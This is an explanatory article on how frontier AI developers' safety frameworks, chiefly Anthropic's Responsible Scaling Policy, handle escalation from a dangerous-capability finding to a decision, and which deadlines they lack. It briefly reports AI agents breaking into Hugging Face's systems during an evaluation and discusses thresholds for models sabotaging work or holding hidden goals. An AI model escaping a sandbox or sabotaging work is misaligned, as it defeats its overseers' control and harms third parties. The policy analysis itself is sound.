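# Escalation steps and review periods in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

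## The steps between a finding and a decision

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do about them. These risks include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that escape human control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines a company's risk management practices and justifies how they keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

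Most frameworks contain capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as levels at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A threshold has no effect until somebody notices that a model may have reached it and somebody with enough authority acts on that finding. The finding usually passes through several people before it reaches the person who can act, and each of them takes time.

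### Origins

Anthropic's policy came first and took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

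OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It tracked four categories of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from "low" to "critical" (OpenAI, 2023). *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), published by Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, introduced Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. Google DeepMind also planned "early warning evaluations" to alert the company before a model reached a CCL. The company now calls a warning level below a CCL an alert threshold. Dragan and colleagues described their framework as part of an approach called responsible capability scaling, the first of nine practices in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

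Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to do something similar. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include all three developers, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to:

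- assess the risks of its models across their life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated
- set out "explicit processes" for a model that meets or exceeds those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all, in the extreme case, if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds
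- assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for all this
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025

Only the last item has a date. The signatories did not commit to a time limit for judging whether a model had crossed a threshold, or for choosing a response once it had. The commitments are voluntary, though Stelling and colleagues note that California and the European Union have since included safety frameworks in their laws. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

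The companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, is the ninth version in less than three years. OpenAI began revising the second version of its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Google added tracked tiers below some of its critical levels in September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

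### The six steps

The process from the first evidence to a change in what the company does can be divided into six steps, though companies merge or reorder some of them.

1. Finding: a test, a monitor or an incident yields the first evidence that a model may be dangerous, and someone passes it on.
2. Determination: the company formally judges whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. Recommendation: advisers propose a response, such as extra safeguards, restricted access, a delayed release or a halt to training.
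4. Executive decision: the chief executive, or someone else with the authority, chooses.
5. Board oversight: directors review the choice, and in some cases must approve it or may reverse it.
6. Carrying out the decision: staff stop the training run, restrict the model or install the safeguards.

Escalation means passing a matter along this path to people with more authority to act.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, a Preparedness team ran the evaluations and reported the results. An advisory group weighed the evidence, and its chair sent the case to OpenAI's leadership with a draft of possible next steps. The chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Changes to a model's official risk score went through the same steps as proposed safeguards, so both could reach the chief executive together. Leadership could also decide without the advisory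 group. OpenAI included this rule so that the group could not "filibuster", but the rule did not stop executives from delaying a decision themselves.

Four offices and bodies recur in the American companies' frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of staff leaders who advise on whether a threshold has been met and recommend safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the company's safety decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the employee responsible for carrying out its policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is an independent body that helps choose and oversee Anthropic's board.

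Few frameworks assign roles this clearly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. In most of the frameworks, they could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may well follow a stricter process than it publishes. But if nobody knows who should decide, a finding can wait a long time without anyone choosing to delay it.

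### Adding up the delay

Total delay is the sum of the time the six steps take:

D = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆

If steps overlap, the days they share count only once. D has a maximum only if all six steps have one. In an invented example, a company's test on 1 March suggests that a new model can carry out cyberattacks that earlier models could not. The company's policy sets a maximum for five of the six steps.

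| Step | Limit in the invented policy | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passed on | 2 days | 2 |
| Determination | none | 60 |
| Recommendation | 7 days | 6 |
| Executive decision | 3 days | 3 |
| Board oversight | 7 days | 5 |
| Carrying out | 1 day | 1 |
| Total | none | 77 |

The company acts on 17 May, after 77 days, having met every limit it set. If it halved all five limits, from 20 days in total to 10, the same case could still take up to 70 days. Adding only a 14-day limit on the determination would have cut it to 31 days. The case could also have taken longer than 77 days, since the testers could have asked for more rounds of experiments.

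Determinations are slow partly because the evidence is seldom clear. OpenAI first assessed that its model Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before announcing in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that it did. Those tests presumably improved the judgement, but they also took time, and a reader of the announcement alone cannot tell how much of the wait was useful.

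It can be hard to say when the period between a finding and a decision began. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through the company's stock-market filings. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November, eight days later, that it had made the determination. But METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's August assessment in unredacted form, considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the determination. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic also based its determination on expectations about future models rather than on current ones, so 118 days is at most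 an outer estimate of the delay.

Anthropic had warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Any such delay comes before the finding, so the sum does not include it. The risk may already be present before anyone has seen evidence of it.

Carrying out a decision can be very quick by comparison. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Other responses take much longer. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was forecasting risks because measures such as hardening security need lead time.

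### Three kinds of time limit

Frameworks contain many dates, and they do different jobs.

A cadence is a fixed interval at which a company must repeat a test or a report. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board, any of whom could change the interval. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, every three to six months. A testing cadence limits how long a new ability can go unnoticed. If a company tests every six months, an ability that appears the day after a test may go unnoticed for nearly six months. Some triggers depend on the model's growth rather than on time. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute, roughly the computing power used to train a model adjusted for better methods, had more than doubled.

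Fixed review intervals can also rush evaluations. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out. It says the extra days improved the results, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason may be a good one, but this is Anthropic's own explanation for extending a deadline it had missed.

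A disclosure deadline limits how long a company may take to tell the public or a government. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. The deadline does not begin until Anthropic makes that determination.

A decision deadline limits how long a company may take to decide what to do, as in "Within 14 days of a finding, the chief executive must approve continued use or stop it." Words such as "promptly" and "urgently" express an intention but don't set a date that anyone can check. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a fast track for severe risks that develop rapidly, under which the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process a report urgently. OpenAI didn't specify how many hours or days this could take.

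A policy can therefore set many deadlines without setting one for the decision. Suppose the invented company also tests its models every three months, publishes a risk report at the end of each quarter and discloses any determination within 30 days of making it. In its report of 31 March, the company mentions the worrying test and says staff are still assessing it. It makes the determination on 2 May and announces it publicly on 1 June, 92 days after the test. The company has met every deadline in its policy, and would have done so even if the determination had taken a year. Anthropic's version 3.4 likewise sets firm intervals for reports and a deadline for disclosure, but no deadline for the determination or the decision.

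### What a gate changes

The harm a delay can do depends on what is happening with the model in the meantime. A gate is a point where work can't continue until someone approves it, and the most familiar gate comes before public release. If the model in the invented case is finished and waiting for release, no customer can use it during the 77-day review, and the company loses 77 days of sales. The company then has a commercial reason to finish the review quickly, which can be dangerous because the easiest way to finish is to approve the release.

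Now suppose that the company's engineers already use the model every day to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. With the same review, the risk now lasts 77 days unless someone stops the work. The exposure lasts 62 days if managers wait for the determination before suspending use, and almost no time if they suspend it on the day of the finding. A slow review does the company little harm in this case, because it can keep using the model throughout. A model still in training raises the same problem, and it may also become more capable during the review.

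Models can also pose such risks before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) to contain highly capable models.

Developers have begun to require reviews earlier in a model's life. OpenAI now divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on a review process before internal deployment. Such a review can hold back only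 a model that has not yet passed it, so if a worrying result comes later, whether halfway through training or in the third month of internal use, someone has to order a halt.

OpenAI's 2023 framework partly covered that case. Only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below could be deployed, and only those at "high" or below could be developed further. The limit on further development applied to training itself, but it depended on someone determining the score, and training could continue until they did.

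An automatic stop removes this dependence. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that training halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. People then work out what happened and whether to resume while training is stopped. This works for events that a monitor can recognise. A gradual change, such as the acceleration that Anthropic reported in November, has no single moment that could trigger the stop, so the length of the exposure still depends on how soon someone decides.

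## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's chief executive (CEO) and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together decide what to do about a model that may be dangerous. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic sets out this arrangement in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. Zinner still linked to it as the current version on 12 November.

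Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: a model that people rely on heavily, and that has extensive access to sensitive assets, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
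- Automated research: models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For now Anthropic measures this only in AI research.

Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate. The company compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

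"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At twice that rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

### How a Risk Report reaches a decision

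Anthropic's decision procedure centers on the Risk Report. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internally used model that the company has determined could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic describes the threats it has considered, its test results and its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. It must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

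Anthropic prepares and approves each report in four steps:

1. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The CEO and the RSO review the report and the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do about developing or deploying its models.
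4. Once they have approved the report, they "promptly" share it with the board and the LTBT, together with their decisions and the internal comments.

The CEO and the RSO therefore make both the determination and the executive decision. They do not need a formal recommendation from a standing advisory group first, like the one the SAG provides at OpenAI. This saves a handover, but it means that the CEO, who is responsible for the company's commercial success, helps judge whether a model is too dangerous. Anthropic has no published rule for what happens if the CEO and the RSO disagree.

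The procedure begins when staff start work on a report. If a researcher sees an alarming test result between reports, these steps don't require her to pass it on within a certain time, or anyone to act on it before the next report. The RSO must approve relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, so the result would presumably reach the RSO if the company were about to make one. But if staff are already using the model and nobody proposes a change, there may be no decision to approve. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must review any internal deployment of a model the report covers that took place between reports, and discuss whether the decision to deploy it still appears reasonable.

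Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or under their own names. They must be able to report to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and to a board member if the report concerns the RSO. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly and to promptly notifying the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Since February 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates. However, a dangerous ability in a model is not itself a breach, and an employee would find it hard to report a slow decision as a breach when the policy sets no deadline for it.

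### The RSO and the Trust

Besides approving Risk Reports with the CEO, the RSO reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, handles reports of breaches and proposes changes to the policy. The RSO also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear, which is a considerable power because many of Anthropic's obligations depend on words such as "significantly", "imminently" and "major".

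The LTBT has fewer powers over individual decisions. It receives approved Risk Reports and regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. It can request an external review of all or part of any report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic added these powers and the briefings in version 3.2, in April 2026. The board must consult the LTBT before it approves a change to the policy. In the ordinary procedure, though, the CEO and the RSO can go ahead without the agreement of the board or the LTBT. Directors can overrule a chief executive under their general authority over the company, but the policy sets no deadline for them to consider doing so.

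The procedure changes when a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to move forward. Both the board and the LTBT must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. A marginal risk analysis considers how much danger a model would add to that already posed by competitors' models. For example, suppose a new model could help people make a known biological weapon, and Anthropic's safeguards leave a serious risk. Anthropic might argue that releasing the model would add little to the danger because two rivals already sell models that give the same help.

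Anthropic needs that approval before it can proceed, and the policy sets no time limit for it. If staff already use the model, they may continue while the directors deliberate, since Anthropic has not promised to suspend use.

A comparison can also influence a decision without the board's approval. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead "partly" by comparison, it must describe the competition in its Risk Report and explain how this affected its assessment. The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only if the comparison played a major role. The policy does not say who decides whether a comparison counts as "partly" or "a major role". The RSO would presumably decide, and would therefore determine whether their own decision to go ahead needs the board's approval.

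### Time limits in version 3.4

Anthropic has set several time limits for reports and reviews.

| Action | Time limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | Cadence |
| Publish after the coverage date, the date as of which the report describes Anthropic's models | Within 30 days | Disclosure deadline |
| Publish an analysis of a public model that Anthropic determines is significantly more capable than those it has analysed | When it deploys the model | Disclosure deadline |
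| Publish an analysis of an internal model that Anthropic determines poses significantly greater risks | Within 30 days of the determination | Disclosure deadline |
| Send a Risk Report to external reviewers, if there is a review | Within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT | Deadline for sharing the report |
| Reviewers comment in public | Within 30 days of receipt | Request to the reviewers |
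| Update the board on reports of noncompliance | Every quarter | Cadence |
| Commission an outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | About once a year | Cadence |

None of these is a decision deadline. The policy sets no time limit for Anthropic to move from a finding to a determination, for the CEO and the RSO to consider a report, or for the board and the LTBT to approve one when their approval is required. Anthropic must tell the board and the LTBT about decisions "promptly", which could mean the same afternoon or the following week. Total delay has no maximum, because none of the six terms in its sum has one.

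The reporting schedule puts some pressure on Anthropic. Every Risk Report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, so Anthropic has to state a view publicly at least every six months. It can meet this requirement by writing that it has probably not crossed the threshold, or that the evidence is unclear, and it can repeat that answer in the next report. But readers can compare the two answers and ask what Anthropic did in between.

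The 30-day deadline for internal models applies only once Anthropic itself determines that a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research, and that these significantly exceed the risks of every model it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic begins using such a model on 2 January and makes the determination on 1 April, it has until 1 May to publish. A later determination would mean a later deadline. For Risk Reports, Anthropic has committed to include any internal model that it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its staff could check whether a model is being used this way more easily than they could check a claim about how much risk has grown.

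The 30-day period does not start when a model in internal use becomes much better at helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of that risk when it released the model to the public. The difference makes some sense, because outsiders cannot ask an unreleased model for help unless they steal it.

### The calendar for external review

External reviewers read a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publish their criticism. They must have experience testing for dangerous abilities, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people conducting the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which claims they dispute and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish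 what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

A review is mandatory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if outside readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the CEO and the RSO cannot prevent a review by themselves by deciding that it is not.

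The dates below show how a mandatory review could run in 2027, with Anthropic and the reviewers using all the time available.

| Date | Event | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Coverage date | |
| 1 March | Anthropic submits the approved report to the board and the LTBT | 0 |
| 8 March | Last day to send the report to the reviewers | 7 |
| 17 March | Last day to publish the report | 16 |
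| 7 April | End of the reviewers' requested 30 days | 37 |

The CEO and the RSO have already made their decision by 1 March, and Anthropic can keep training or deploying the models without waiting for the reviewers. If the reviewers find a serious error on 7 April, the company may have been acting on it for more than five weeks. The reviewers can also take longer than 37 days, because Anthropic only asks them to keep to the schedule.

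The public will normally see the report before the external reviewers' criticism. Anthropic must publish the report within 30 days of the coverage date, while the reviewers have 30 days from when they receive the finished report. Anthropic says it will try to work towards completing the external review before the board and the LTBT conduct theirs, and that it may later require this. That order would let the directors read the criticism before responding to the report, although the CEO and the RSO might still decide without it.

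It is unclear whether Anthropic now has a highly capable model. It based its November determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. However, mandatory review depends on a model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic can meet the threshold through its pace of progress without identifying a particular model that has crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

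### The calendar for a model released between reports

A model can be public for about seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January 2027 with a coverage date of 1 January, and releases a new model on 2 January, one day too late for the report. If Anthropic determines that the new model is not significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it does not have to analyse the model separately.

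Anthropic takes the full six months and publishes its next Risk Report on 31 July, with a coverage date of 1 July. This is the first report that must include the model, and by then customers have been using it for 210 days. If Anthropic had chosen the shortest interval, three months, the report would have appeared on 30 April, after 118 days of customer use.

Customers might still have some information in the meantime, because Anthropic publishes system cards with its new models and may voluntarily include a recent release in a Risk Report. However, a system card does not have to go through the Risk Report approval procedure or assess the overall risk from all of Anthropic's models. The wait also depends on Anthropic correctly judging that the new model is not much more capable than the earlier ones. If customers discover in March that it is much more capable, the policy does not specify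 whether Anthropic must then publish the analysis that would have been due on the day of release.

Until July 2026, this gap could have been shorter. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in version 3.4 because it had struggled to include very recent developments while keeping the reports thorough. This concern is reasonable for a long document about several models, and the allowance adds at most a month to the wait.

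### Earlier versions

The table lists the changes that matter most for who decides and when, drawn from Anthropic's change log.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability and safeguards reports; longer interval between full assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI research |
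| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the LTBT over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised rules for analyses between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 30-day allowance for coverage dates; fewer staff see fully unredacted reports |

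Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards of increasing strength. ASL-2 was the standard for ordinary models. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the corresponding safeguards.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The RSO could also order an assessment at any time. Testing and the resulting decision were "ideally" to finish within about a month of the model reaching either threshold.

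This one-month target was not binding, but it was much closer to a decision deadline than anything in version 3.4. It also had a better starting point, because the month began when the model reached the fourfold increase or a set time had passed, whether or not Anthropic had recognised that the model was dangerous. If a model reached the fourfold increase on 1 March, employees could ask at the beginning of April why nobody had made a decision, while version 3.4 gives them no such date.

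Under the earlier policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) also made the decisions. Staff wrote a capability report on what the model could do and, if it needed stronger safeguards, a safeguards report on whether those were good enough. The CEO and the RSO had to share the reports and their decision on them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before deployment. The directors did not have to approve anything, but they had a chance to object before the release. Under version 3.4, the CEO and the RSO must notify them promptly after approving a Risk Report, whether or not the company has already acted.

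The two versions also treat uncertainty differently. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so a long and inconclusive investigation could end in stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, the consequences of meeting the automated research threshold follow only after Anthropic determines that it has met it. If the evidence stays unclear, the company can continue under its existing arrangements.

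When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk. The CEO and the RSO could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network, if these gave the same level of assurance. If such measures failed, the company would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the required security was in place. Version 2.2 set no deadline in days for any of these steps.

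### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended this system for future thresholds. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but for more dangerous models it now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. At the automated research threshold, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development, and testing models for hidden goals. It does not promise to stop if those measures fall short of the recommendation.

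Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every company that can build such models. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.4 that this situation had not yet arisen but said it looked likely enough to prepare for.

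Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point out that declaring a threshold crossed could have obliged Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. If the people deciding have no deadline, they can avoid such obligations by continuing to investigate.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. The rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, though the timing will look suspicious to some readers. Anthropic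 also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had committed to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

The earlier commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund recount that in version 1.0, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened the exception, and by version 2.2 a footnote allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

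Williams and Freund write that, in practice, Anthropic began with strong safeguards under the old policy and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the new policy therefore favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured holding back.

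### What Appendix A says about delay

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay its work. In the first, Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A long delay could therefore end the commitment by giving competitors time to catch up.

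The other situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic must then match or exceed the overall protection they provide, and delay its work until it does. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

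The two commitments to delay don't cover the case that most concerned Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither commitment applies. Amodei has said that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). With gaps that short, it would be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

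Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists and will have to use its best judgement. The policy sets no deadline for that judgement and no minimum length for a delay. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that Appendix A does not cover. It added this clarification in version 3.1, after readers found version 3.0's wording unclear.

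### How critics and defenders read the change

Much of the criticism is about trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that safety promises by any AI company are worthless. In the essay's reading, Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first.

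Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, accepted part of this criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone under some conditions, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He still supported nearly all of the changes, partly because he thought some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work.

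Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued about what an earlier text on such commitments had promised. One conceded that the text had discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government policy, but noted that it had also said developers would delay AI work if they needed time to put safeguards in place. The reader thought it would be strange to take this as a promise to delay only if everyone else did too. A footnote can limit what a company has strictly promised without changing what most people believe it has promised, and Anthropic benefited from that belief.

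Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more favourable after studying it. They worry that Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the old commitment. A company that stopped work would send governments and competitors a credible warning, and would attract more attention than one that published a report calling the danger unacceptable but kept selling the model. Their concern is limited because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy.

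Williams and Freund also compare three options for Anthropic if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could have paused and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish its reasoning, which Williams and Freund think was the best of the three. The comparison leaves out timing. A promise to pause gives Anthropic a reason not to admit a danger, so dropping the promise might lead it to make determinations sooner, but it also reduces what Anthropic has to do after one.

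 Anthropic's determination of November 2026 fits that reading, since the company made it without having to halt anything.

Williams and Freund wanted more commitments that do not depend on competitors. For example, they suggest requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level. They think this would add a check to the ordinary procedure, in which the CEO and the RSO now decide alone, with relatively little burden. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and that outside review is mandatory only under narrow conditions.

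Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, although no published commitment required the delay. Mathur reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and alignment work and that no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He described the company's recent measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, he or a later CEO could reverse them without changing the policy.

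## Anthropic's decisions in practice

Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for decisions, so its past decisions are the best guide to how long the company takes. Three have enough published dates to reconstruct part of the timeline from finding to action: the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the review of Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely in February 2026, and the halt to cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which usually writes "we decided" without naming anyone.

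### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, before it knew whether the model needed them. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May 2025. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, resembled the current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

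After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had determined by then that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to start finding their faults. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold that ordinary safeguards were sufficient. But it had improved on test tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. Anthropic gives no date for the decision, but it came less than three months before Opus 4 launched.

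Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, and wrote that this takes longer to determine as models approach a threshold. It therefore released Opus 4 with the safeguards in place and continued evaluating it. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 standard.

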